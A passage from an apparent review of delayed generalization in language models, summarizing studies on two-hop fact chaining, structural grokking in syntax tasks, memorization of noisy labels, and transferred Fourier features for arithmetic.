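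At the moment of memorization, at least one move fully restored the answer in 73% of the 26 Llama 3.1 8B runs that later succeeded and 63% of the 43 such runs with Qwen2.5 7B. Without patching, the models answered correctly in only 12% and 5% of these runs. As in modular addition, the visible improvement came after an internal change that the accuracy curve didn't show. But these runs again used two facts, so a shortcut between the two trained answers is possible.

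They attribute the stalled runs to gradients that nearly vanish after memorization. The chaining question is not in the training data, so the model's failure on it adds nothing to the loss.

AdamW complicates this because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which covers roughly the last 1,000 steps at the default setting. In a 60-step run, the large early gradients dominate the estimate, so the updates shrink along with the loss. In a longer run, the estimate adjusts, and small gradients can again produce sizable updates unless rounding has reduced them to zero. The 1,000-fact runs continued for more than 3,000 steps after memorization, and chaining still didn't improve. Even if the weights kept moving, nothing in the training data pushed them toward chaining.

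### How much patching recovers

At the end of the 1,000-fact runs, moving the state between the best pair of layers raised Qwen2.5 7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%. Every other model also improved, reaching 32% to 54% on biomedical facts and 18% to 31% on academic ones.

These figures are upper limits. Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if *any* pair of layers gave the right answer, so a 28-layer model had 784 attempts at each question. As a control, they inserted the state from an unrelated question, which helped much less. But the control allowed only 28 attempts, one per layer, so the comparison favors self-patching.

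A test in the first version of the paper largely avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues chose two moves for all questions, one from a late layer to the middle and one from an early layer to the middle.

| Chaining accuracy, biomedical facts | No patching | Unrelated state, best layer | Two fixed moves | Best of all moves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 15.0% | 34.9% | 44.0% |
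| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 18.4% | 43.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 19.4% | 40.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 20.7% | 32.1% | 40.4% |

Two attempts recovered most of what 784 or more attempts did, so chance can't explain most of the gain. The choice of layers came from the same experiments, so the fixed moves may look a little better than they would on new data. The later version of the paper replaced this test with a training method.

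Other controls support the claim that the moved state carries the relevant fact. In failed two-fact runs with Qwen2.5 7B, patching the entity in the question gave the right answer 64% of the time, versus 14% for a random position. The researchers also inserted the saved state from the *training* question about the embryo into the chaining question. The same pairs of layers tended to work, with a correlation of 0.80, so the model had already formed the useful representation when it recalled the single fact.

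The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting is less informative. Asking Qwen2.5 7B to reason in two written steps raised chaining accuracy to 39% but lowered intersection accuracy from 77% to 40%. The scoring counted any output without the label "Answer:" as wrong, so some of those errors may have been formatting problems.

### Training the middle layers directly

If the fact is stored in the wrong layers, training could move it. Dai and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the entity's state halfway through the model (h_mid) toward its state three-quarters of the way through (h_late):

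L = ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

The later state is a fixed target, so this term changes only the layers up to the middle. The training data still contain only single facts, and the finished model needs no patching.

Across three runs per model, average chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for the 3B model. The gains for Llama were smaller, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Accuracy kept rising after memorization, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning it stayed flat. This fits the idea that the ordinary loss stops providing a useful signal, although the extra term also gives the model a direction to move in.

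Even so, the best model failed on more than 80% of the questions. The direction of the alignment matters less than the theory might suggest. In Qwen2.5 3B, pulling layer 18 toward the *earlier* layer 11 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.9%.

### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi proposes a more specific explanation, based on the edited real-world facts described earlier. One edit made Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of her country. Another edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, and the model then gave Rome as the capital of gelato's home country.

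In the first example, the model had learned to output "Latvia" but couldn't use the country to start another lookup. In the second, it still used the old country. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output a word, but the second hop needs the middle layers to represent "the country she is a citizen of" as they would the name "Latvia".

Shi first found that inserting the original model's representation of the right entity at layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B made the second hop more accurate, but inserting it at late layers didn't. When Shi blocked later words from attending to the entity's position from layer 24 onward, 99% of correct answers stayed correct, so the model has extracted the information about the entity by then.

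The next measurement was the distance between the fine-tuned model's state for the phrase and the original model's state for the new entity's name. At layer 24, the median relative squared distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made recall nearly perfect but left the representation required for the second hop slightly farther from its target.

Shi's remedy adds this distance to the training loss. For a phrase *d* such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" and a new entity *o*, the added term is

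L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖².

Here h(d) is the state of the model being trained at the end of the phrase, and e(o) is the original model's state when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Latvia". Both come from the same layer. A second term, L_keep, holds the same phrase for three other people close to its original state, so that the edit doesn't make everyone Latvian. The full loss is

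L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text. The added terms reduced the distance at layer 24 to 0.16.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Shi's added terms | Original model, original facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 78% | 61% |

These scores count an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, in either of two wordings of the question. A stricter rule that rejects outputs naming the intermediate entity or the old answer lowers Qwen2.5 7B's score to 50%, compared with 15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% for the original model. The method still works well under this rule, though less well than the headline figure suggests.

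The method's effect seems to depend on the choice of target. When Shi kept the layer, loss weight and phrases the same but pulled the state toward the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, accuracy fell to 22–23% across the three smaller models, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On the test by Balesni and colleagues that links fictional people to real entities, the original target raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49%. Llama scored 67% when the question named the real entity directly, which is about the most the method could achieve.

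Shi also tested Dai and colleagues' loss term, which scored 23% on Qwen2.5 7B, 11% on Llama and 25% on Qwen3, all below ordinary fine-tuning. Llama also kept only 7% of its correct answers to unrelated questions. These results count against the method but don't refute the diagnosis, because the two experiments differed. Dai and colleagues trained on 1,000 facts at once, with both hops new, while Shi trained on one edit at a time and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second hop.

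In both accounts, the middle layers lack a usable representation after ordinary fine-tuning, but the accounts differ on what that representation should be. Shi's target comes from the original model, which can't supply a connection between IGFBP3 and mecasermin if it never learned one. The method could put IGFBP3 in the right form for the second lookup, but the second fact would also need to be stored where that lookup can access it.

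Shi didn't track the representation over a long run, so the experiment can't rule out a late improvement. But the finished runs show no partial progress toward the target, and ordinary fine-tuning can lower accuracy. Shi rewrote facts that Qwen2.5 7B already knew, without changing their content, and tested the model on new two-hop questions about them. Accuracy fell from 75% to 57% after ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 89% with the added terms. If fine-tuning makes a known fact harder to combine with others, more of the same training may not help.

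### Memorize first, then learn what the facts mean

A small change in the training data can make memorized facts usable much sooner than waiting for a late improvement would. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) split fine-tuning into two phases. In their main experiment, they first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to memorize invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it briefly on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", which gave the symbol a meaning.

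The model memorized 100 pairs for each of five relations over 20 epochs, after which its average accuracy on ordinary questions was 36%. After one epoch of training on 50 of the pairs for each relation, all with the same wording, accuracy on ten other wordings rose to 76%. For pairs left out of this second phase, the average probability of the right answer to the trained wording also rose, from 0.18 to 0.79. Unrelated questions about the same people didn't produce these answers, so the model had learned what the symbol meant and not just which names went together.

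Extra memorization helped up to a point. Wu and colleagues started the second phase from copies of the model saved at different epochs. Recall of a set of 100 facts about authors had reached 100% by epoch 6.

| Epochs of memorization | Recall | Accuracy on new wordings after phase two | Probability of the right answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
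| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

Training beyond perfect recall therefore improved the stored facts in a way that recall accuracy couldn't show, but the model needed the second phase to gain the new ability. That phase could be very small. When Wu and colleagues limited it to one fact and one wording for eight epochs, accuracy on new wordings still reached about 75%.

These tests mostly query a single fact in different words or another language, which is easier than chaining facts. The model had already learned the concept of a mother and only had to connect the symbol to it. Wu and colleagues describe their evidence on reasoning as preliminary, so their method isn't yet a solution to the two-hop problem. Still, when a model can recall a fact but not use it, a few examples of the intended use may be worth trying before training for much longer.

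### Connecting facts to existing circuits

In the first version of their paper, Dai and colleagues distinguish their results from grokking. They write that the failure comes "not from learning new reasoning circuits, but from aligning with them". Shi's results support this when the second fact comes from pretraining, since the model can complete the chain once it has the right representation of the intermediate entity. The evidence is weaker when both facts are new. Even the best move recovered at most 54% of the chaining questions, so something else may be missing in the rest.

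The successful runs clearly meet the first criterion for grokking, because the models recalled all their training facts before they could use them. They mostly meet the second, since few models answered the chaining question correctly when they had just memorized the facts, but the possible shortcut makes it hard to say how accurate guessing would be. The third criterion is a delay, which was short for chaining, but the runs were too brief to reveal a long one.

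The fourth criterion, a steep rise, is hard to judge. Each timed run has only one test question, so its accuracy must jump from 0 to 100% even if the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. The larger runs have hundreds of questions, enough to distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one, but their accuracy didn't rise. On the fifth criterion, self-patching gives real evidence of an internal change, but the change is in where the model can use a fact. The experiments don't show a generalizing circuit replacing a memorizing one.

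"Delayed generalization" therefore describes the successful runs better. Dai and colleagues also write that other researchers have confirmed grokking in the pretraining and fine-tuning of large transformers. Of the three works they cite, two trained small transformers from random weights and the third studied pretraining.

The circuit-efficiency account also predicts no grokking from this kind of data, however long training continues. Every training question asks for a single arbitrary fact, which the model can only memorize. Learning to chain facts wouldn't lower the training loss or replace any memorized answers.

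## Grammar and noisy labels, where pretrained models generalize early

The biomedical facts in Dai and colleagues' experiments were new to the models, but English grammar is present in every sentence of a language model's pretraining text. A pretrained model may therefore already have the features it needs for a grammar exercise and generalize without a delay. Small transformers trained from scratch on the same kind of exercise sometimes generalize only after a long delay, so comparing them with pretrained models shows what pretraining changes.

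### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Question formation turns a statement into a question, so "The cat does purr" becomes "Does the cat purr?" A model could learn to move the first helper verb (such as *does* or *don't*), which is a word-order rule. Or it could learn to move the main clause's helper verb, which requires working out how the words group into phrases. Linguists draw these groupings as a tree, so this is a tree rule.

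The two rules give the same answer to every question in the training set. They differ only when a clause about the subject puts another helper verb ahead of the main one.

| | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The cat does chase the birds that don't sing. | The cat that doesn't sleep does purr. |
| Word-order rule | Does the cat chase the birds that don't sing? | Doesn't the cat that sleep does purr? |
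| Tree rule | Does the cat chase the birds that don't sing? | Does the cat that doesn't sleep purr? |

Tense reinflection changes a sentence from past to present. "The zebra near the yak smiled" becomes "The zebra near the yak smiles" whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. In the test sentence "The zebra near the yaks smiled", the verb should become "smiles", but a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "smile".

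Each exercise has two held-out sets. The ordinary validation set contains new sentences of the same kinds as the training set, so either rule scores 100%. The generalization set contains only sentences on which the rules disagree. Researchers usually score question formation by the first word of the answer. By this measure, the word-order rule scores 0% on the generalization set, the tree rule scores 100%, and a random choice between the two helper verbs scores 50%.

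*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) gave these exercises to networks trained from scratch. It found no settings under which a network without a built-in tree structure followed the tree rule across tasks. Early studies of transformers reached a similar conclusion.

### A late switch to the tree rule

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that the earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, starting from ten different sets of random weights at each depth. At the best depth, ordinary validation accuracy leveled off early, when average accuracy on the generalization set was still below 40% for question formation and below 50% for tense reinflection. By the end of training, generalization accuracy had risen to between 80% and 90% on the first task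 and nearly 80% on the second. They called this delayed improvement structural grokking.

Models of intermediate depth did best. Very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never passed 80%, and later studies used six layers for question formation and four for tense reinflection. The weight norm grew at every depth, whether or not the models generalized, so a falling norm can't explain the switch. The best depth stood out on a measure of how closely a model's internal computation resembles a tree, but this is only a correlation, because Murty and colleagues didn't alter the tree-like computation to see whether the answers changed.

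Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, confirmed the delay, then searched for subnetworks by switching off some attention heads, the components that move information between words, without changing any weights. By about step 6,000, they could find a subnetwork that was perfect on ordinary questions and scored 0% on the generalization set, as a model following the word-order rule would. By about step 9,000, they could find another that scored 100% on the generalization set, although the full network still scored only 5%. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so it didn't create the rules by itself.

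At a batch size of 8, the first 6,000 steps cover fewer than half of the 100,000 training examples, so the network can't have been relying on memorized answers at that point. It had learned a general rule, but the wrong one. In structural grokking, the network switches from one rule to another, rather than from memorized answers to a rule as in modular addition. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) draws the same distinction.

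As in modular addition, the better computation formed well before it showed in the network's accuracy. But Ahuja and colleagues could still find subnetworks for both the old and the better computation at the end of training, even as the full network's answers moved closer to the tree rule. This is good evidence of an internal change, though the change was less complete than the cleanup Nanda and colleagues observed.

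The delay depends on ambiguous training data. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the tree rule, which helped more than hundreds of thousands of extra training steps. The network generalized perfectly after a few thousand steps, and the word-order subnetwork never formed.

Qin and colleagues found that the statements a model only has to copy, which make up half of the standard training set, also affect which rule it learns. Some of these statements have a clause inside the subject, like "The cat that doesn't sleep does purr." When the researchers removed all such sentences, none of 50 runs learned the tree rule for question formation. When every copied statement had this form, most runs strongly favored the tree rule. The researchers argue that the delay comes from mixing sentences that favor different rules, and that without this mix a model adopts one of the rules immediately.

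Their average curves are also harder to interpret because individual runs differed. Some settled near 0% or 100% on the generalization set, while others swung up and down throughout training, even though ordinary accuracy stayed perfect. Murty and colleagues describe a gradual rise, but an average over ten runs can't show how steep a typical run was. An unstable run could look like a late success if training ended while its generalization accuracy was high.

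The results also depend on how the model is scored. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) retested transformers with about 200,000 weights, trained from scratch. On question formation, the standard transformer favored the tree rule when they scored only the first word, but the word-order rule when they scored the whole sentence. It also followed the word-order rule on a version of tense reinflection. They trained to convergence but not far beyond it, so these results don't contradict the late switch. However, the results suggest that first-word accuracy can overstate how well a model has learned the tree rule.

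### The loss has to cover the whole sentence

Murty and colleagues trained their models as language models, so the loss covered every word, including those in the original statement. Earlier studies had trained models only to produce the answer. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, with five runs for each combination.

- Language modeling predicts every word of the statement and the answer.
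- Sequence-to-sequence training uses one part of the network to read the statement and another to write the answer, and the loss covers only the answer.
- Prefix language modeling uses a single network, but the loss again covers only the answer.
- Classification predicts just the helper verb or verb form that the rules disagree about.
- Cloze completion fills in masked words in the answer.

Nearly all the models mastered the ordinary validation set, but only language modeling consistently produced high accuracy on the generalization sets. It averaged about 75% on question formation, with some runs at 100% and others much lower. Prefix language modeling sometimes came close. With 12 layers, it averaged 60% on question formation, and three of its five runs reached 100%.

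Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the tree rule is the simpler choice when the model has to predict whole sentences. A short word-order rule is enough to choose the first helper verb, but predicting every word is easier for a model that has learned which words belong together, and it can reuse what it learned to form the question. They supported this by comparing formal grammars. In most cases the grammar with tree structure gave the better combination of simplicity and fit to the data, and in a case where it didn't, the transformers failed to learn the tree rule.

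Fine-tuning runs often compute the loss only on the answers. This would be a poor choice for a model with random weights, but it may matter less for a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict whole sentences.

### Pretrained models start with the tree rule

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four pretrained sequence-to-sequence models: T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They tested question formation and passivization, but not tense reinflection. Passivization turns "The dog by the tree chased the cat" into "The cat was chased by the dog by the tree." A model that simply moves the second noun to the front would instead write that the tree was chased.

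They fine-tuned for 10 epochs on 100,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 7,800 steps, and tested the models every 500 steps. To separate the effects of pretraining and model size, they also trained the same four architectures from random weights for up to 500 epochs. The table gives the share of English generalization sentences in which the model moved the right word. The pretrained figures are averages over the whole run, while the random-weight figures are the best scores at any point.

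| Model | Questions, pretrained | Questions, random weights | Passives, pretrained | Passives, random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T5 | 87% | 48% | 100% | 25% |
| mT5 | 99% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| BART | 96% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| mBART | 59% | 48% | 80% | 29% |

All four pretrained models had learned the ordinary version of each task by the first test at step 500, less than one epoch into training. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch needed 15 to 20 epochs, and then scored only 7% on the generalization set for questions and 4% for passives.

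The better models' averages are too high for generalization to have been delayed much. If mT5 averaged 99% over about 15 tests, it must have scored above 75% on the first, even if it made all its errors there. Its generalization accuracy was therefore already far above the floor when it had just learned the task, so the run does not meet the second criterion for grokking. Any delay must have occurred within the first 500 steps.

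mBART is less clear. It averaged 59% on questions but passed 90% at its best, which could mean either a late rise or large fluctuations. Mueller and colleagues report that whole-sentence accuracy was often unstable for all the pretrained models, so fluctuations are the likelier explanation. The main errors of the pretrained models were dropped phrases, not a return to the word-order rule.

The models also did well on German, but the passivization test may inflate scores for the tree rule. DuSell and Cotterell found that the nouns in the test have different case endings from those in the training set, so the word-order rule doesn't fit the test sentences properly.

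The random-weight runs complicate the claim by Murty and colleagues that earlier studies failed because they stopped training too soon. These models trained for 500 epochs, about 20 times as many as in structural grokking, yet none learned the tree rule. Their depth may have been a problem, as Murty and colleagues also suggest, and the sequence-to-sequence objective probably was too. Pretrained models learned the rule with the same objective in a fraction of an epoch.

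Exposure to the answers during pretraining probably doesn't explain this result. Mueller and colleagues searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 suitable pairs, none of which distinguished the two rules, and estimated that the full English portion contained about two that did. The estimate is rough, but a model would learn very little from two examples among billions of sentences.

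Sentences with a clause inside the subject were far more common. About 0.45% of the sample had both such a clause and a helper verb, which would come to roughly 17 million sentences across mT5's English pretraining text. Qin and colleagues found that sentences of this kind favor the tree rule, even when the model only has to copy them. Pretraining therefore probably provides the tree structure without including examples of the exercise. The type of text may matter too. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites work by Mueller and Linzen in which models learned tree rules more readily when pretraining began with simpler, child-directed speech.

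So if learning the tree rule involves a delay, most of that delay happens during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. This conclusion is based on models from 2020 and 2021. The follow-up experiments by Ahuja, Qin, DuSell and their colleagues all started from random weights, so they don't show whether a current language model would behave like mT5.

### Useful patterns first, wrong labels last

The labels in grammar exercises are all correct. Deliberately wrong labels make it easier to see when a model memorizes, because no general rule will produce them. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned the pretrained model BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in news text. They randomly changed up to half of the training labels and tracked performance on the clean and corrupted examples separately.

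They found three phases.

- Fitting. Training and validation performance both rise quickly as BERT learns patterns that apply to most examples.
- Settling. Both curves stay nearly flat for several epochs. BERT gives the corrupted words their original, correct labels, so it scores worse than chance on the labels in its training set.
- Memorization. BERT starts to reproduce the wrong labels. Training performance rises again, while validation performance falls.

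With 30% of the labels corrupted, validation performance during the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. The model fit clean examples before corrupted ones so consistently that most of the errors could be identified from training loss alone. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues split the examples into two groups by training loss. At 30% noise, the high-loss group contained 96% of all the corrupted examples, and 98% of the examples in it were corrupted.

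This is the reverse of grokking, because held-out performance saturates before training performance does, giving a delay ratio below 1. With clean labels, BERT's validation performance stayed level however long training continued, with no second rise.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same type, went through the same phases. A BERT that started from random weights had no settling phase and steadily memorized the errors, which led Tänzer and colleagues to attribute that phase to pretraining. But an image model pretrained on photographs also began memorizing wrong labels immediately, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a settling phase. BERT also needed enough examples of a category to generalize. Even with clean labels, if fewer than about 25 training sentences contained place names, it could fit those sentences without learning to recognize places in new ones.

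### When to stop training

Early stopping ends a run when validation performance stops improving and keeps the best saved copy. It works well for BERT with noisy labels. Once BERT has learned the general patterns, the remaining training loss comes mostly from the wrong labels, and the only way to reduce it is to memorize them. Further training can therefore make the model worse. The settling phase is long, so the exact stopping point is unimportant.

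In modular addition, every training answer follows the rule, so the network can switch to it without getting any of them wrong. Early stopping would end the run while the network was still learning the rule.

Validation performance is flat in both cases, but training accuracy can help tell them apart. It is close to 100% on a grokking plateau but well below that during BERT's settling phase, because the model is not fitting the wrong labels. High training accuracy isn't always followed by a later improvement, as the runs on isolated facts showed.

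Ordinary validation accuracy can't detect structural grokking, because a model that follows the word-order rule already scores perfectly. Murty and colleagues saw the model improve on the tree rule only because they had a separate set of sentences on which the two rules disagree. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on data with a likely shortcut needs a similar test set before deciding when to stop.

### How well the order holds up

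Later work shows that a model doesn't need pretraining to generalize before it memorizes wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from random weights on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted problems, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced those errors and still answered new problems almost perfectly. Training on a two-hop task followed a similar pattern.

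The order of memorization and generalization therefore depends on whether a rule is faster to learn than the individual answers, as in Song and Ye's experiments. Pretraining and plenty of consistent data can both make the rule faster to learn.

Memorized errors also depended on the general computation. In the addition network, the logit lens often showed the correct digit in a middle layer before the wrong one replaced it near the output. In the two-hop network, erasing the bridge entity impaired recall of the memorized wrong answers. Both networks memorized by adapting the existing circuit instead of forming a separate one, so the picture of two competing circuits doesn't fit every case. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) looked for a similar order across the layers of pretrained models, including BERT and Pythia. On some text-classification datasets, the original label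 was readable in earlier layers than the wrong one, but the pattern varied widely between tasks.

The safe plateau that Tänzer and colleagues found may depend on the label errors being random. *NoiseBench* (2024) fine-tuned models to recognize names using labels with real mistakes from crowd workers, automatic labeling and language models. The models memorized these mistakes immediately, but memorized simulated ones only after a delay. Real mistakes are often systematic, which probably makes them easier to learn.

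Newer language models can also memorize text before they reach their best held-out performance. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights, including Llama 3 and Mistral, for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. They counted an example as memorized if the model, given a short passage from it, reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before validation loss or task performance reached its best value.

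This only partly reverses the BERT result. A model can copy a correct passage and still learn the general pattern, but to fit a wrong label it has to make an exception. Slack and Al Moubayed didn't corrupt any labels, so their experiment doesn't test whether Llama 3 would resist wrong ones as BERT did. It does show that stopping at the best validation score won't necessarily prevent memorization. When they instead stopped once the models' output overlapped too much with the training text, the share of memorized examples for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 fell from 26% to 12%, and task performance fell by about 8%.

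## Arithmetic with inherited representations

Pretrained models probably do well on grammar exercises because they already have suitable features, but the grammar experiments didn't isolate those features or test them in another network. Researchers can do both with modular addition because the sines and cosines that solve it are easy to recognize in a pretrained model. Researchers can then transfer these features to a network that lacks them and measure the effect on the delay in generalization.

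### How a pretrained model adds

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion weights) to add two numbers between 0 and 260. They trained it on 80% of the pairs, worded as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." After 50 epochs it answered 99.74% of the held-out questions correctly. The same architecture trained from random weights reached 94.44% after 500 epochs. Its wrong answers were off by at most 2, and many were off by 1.

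To find out how the fine-tuned model adds, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, which gave a score for every number from 0 to 520. They used a Fourier transform to split each set of scores into waves. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at every tenth number, such as 98, 108 and 118. In the last 15 layers, waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

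For 15 + 93, long-period waves favor numbers close to 108 but don't single it out. The period-2 wave rules out 107 and 109, and the period-10 wave leaves 98, 108 and 118, of which only 108 is close enough to the long-period waves' estimate. The modular-addition network also combines waves, but it needs no estimate of size because its answers wrap around.

Zhou and colleagues tested this account by removing either the slow or the fast waves. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

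| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly make it exact. The errors fit this division. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, the model's errors were multiples of 10, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. The model trained from scratch had no prominent fast waves, which explains its near misses.

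Fine-tuning probably didn't create this method of adding. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, pretrained models that they prompted with four worked examples but did not fine-tune. Most of these models' errors were multiples of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2).

### The value of pretrained number embeddings

The same periods appear in the embeddings that pretrained models use for numbers. To test whether these embeddings matter, Zhou and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2-small on the addition questions. Starting from random weights, it reached 53.95% accuracy after 700 epochs. When they froze the pretrained embeddings and randomized all the other weights, it learned faster and reached 100% in all five runs.

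However, a strong wave in an embedding doesn't prove that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in plain counts of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network) on the same text, then tried to read each number's last digit from its embedding with a linear classifier. The classifier scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings (0 is chance and 100 is perfect) but stayed at chance on the LSTM's, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10.

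This is possible because the peak depends only on the average position of the numbers that share a last digit. Suppose an embedding places each number on a line at its last digit plus *B* times its number of complete tens. With *B* = 0.01, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 7 and 8, so the last digit is easy to read. With *B* = 1, the numbers 8, 17 and 26 all lie at 8, so their position doesn't identify the last digit. The peak is equally high for both values of *B*.

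Fu and colleagues therefore criticize earlier studies, including Zhou and colleagues', for inferring too much from such peaks. But removing the waves from GPT-2-XL and transplanting the embeddings into GPT-2-small provide separate evidence that the features are useful. Fu and colleagues also showed that useful number features depend on the pretraining text. When they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random from the overall distribution, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

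Zhou and colleagues reported validation and test accuracy but not when each model fitted its training set, so the addition experiments don't measure a delay ratio. They also lowered the learning rate to zero during each run, so a flat curve at the end doesn't prove that GPT-2-small couldn't have improved further. Useful features also don't guarantee success, since GPT-2-XL showed similar waves after 25 epochs of fine-tuning on multiplication, but its validation accuracy was only about 75%.

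### Moving parts between networks that have grokked

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) measured how inherited features affect grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on one operation modulo 97 until it grokked. They then copied either its embedding or its body (everything except the embedding and output layer) into a new network, froze it, and trained the rest of the network on another operation.

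| Operation already learned | Effect of its frozen embedding | Effect of its frozen body |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Speeds up subtraction, hinders multiplication | Speeds up multiplication, fails on subtraction |
| Subtraction | Speeds up addition, hinders multiplication | Fails on all three, including subtraction |
| Multiplication | Hinders addition and subtraction | Speeds up addition, fails on subtraction |

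Some of the harmful combinations failed even when the training set contained 90% of the table. Furuta and colleagues explain the results for embeddings by comparing the frequencies each operation uses. Addition and subtraction both rely on a few, whereas multiplication uses all of them about equally.

A possible explanation for why the body can still transfer between addition and multiplication comes from number theory. Multiplication modulo a prime is also a rotation if the nonzero numbers are placed around a circle in a suitable order. Modulo 7, that order can be 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each number is three times the one before. Multiplying by 2 moves any number two places along the circle. Addition and multiplication could therefore share a rotating computation but need different arrangements of the numbers. Furuta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

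Furuta and colleagues also found that networks can grok all three operations with a frozen random embedding, so an embedding learned for the wrong operation can be worse than a random one. The subtraction body failed even on subtraction, which shows that a failed transfer doesn't prove that two tasks need different features. They attribute this failure to the asymmetry of the operation, but the body may also have depended on the particular embedding it was trained with.

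Inherited parts helped most with simple extensions of the original operation. When trained on 30% of the table, a network starting from random weights failed to learn 2*a* + *b* or *ab* + *b*. A network with an embedding inherited from addition learned the first, and one with a body inherited from multiplication learned the second. The benefits rarely extended to more complicated formulas. With 90% of the table, a network starting from random weights learned *a*³ + *ab*, but every network with an inherited part failed.

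Freezing the embedding makes these experiments more restrictive than full fine-tuning, which can change an unsuitable embedding. They are closer to LoRA runs that also leave the embedding frozen.

### Copying an embedding from a weaker network

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, avoided permanent freezing with a method called GrokTransfer, which has two steps.

1. Train a small network on the task until it begins to generalize. It doesn't need to reach high accuracy.
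2. Give a larger network the embedding E = AB, where A is the small network's embedding and B is a random matrix that converts it to the larger size. Then train the whole network, including A and B.

Xu and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on addition modulo 113 until it reached 30% test accuracy, then used its embedding to initialize an eight-layer transformer, which generalized with little delay. Training both networks took about 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for training the transformer from scratch. With a transferred embedding, a two-layer transformer reached 95% test accuracy 46 epochs after it reached 95% training accuracy. The gap was 1,119 epochs with GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying part of the gradient.

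GrokTransfer still requires a search for useful features. When Xu and colleagues copied the embedding before the small network had grokked, the larger network generalized poorly or late. The small network still goes through the delay, but each of its training steps takes very little compute. Pretraining could play the small network's role in fine-tuning if it produced features that suit the new task.

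### Why the right features remove the delay

Xu and colleagues proved that a transferred embedding can remove the delay in a simple case. In their example, each input has 80,000 numbers. The first two, the signal, are each 1 or −1, and the label is their product. The rest are noise, each 0.05 or −0.05, and together form a vector ten times as long as the signal. A network with 2,048 hidden units fitted 400 training examples by epoch 5 but began to generalize only around epoch 80.

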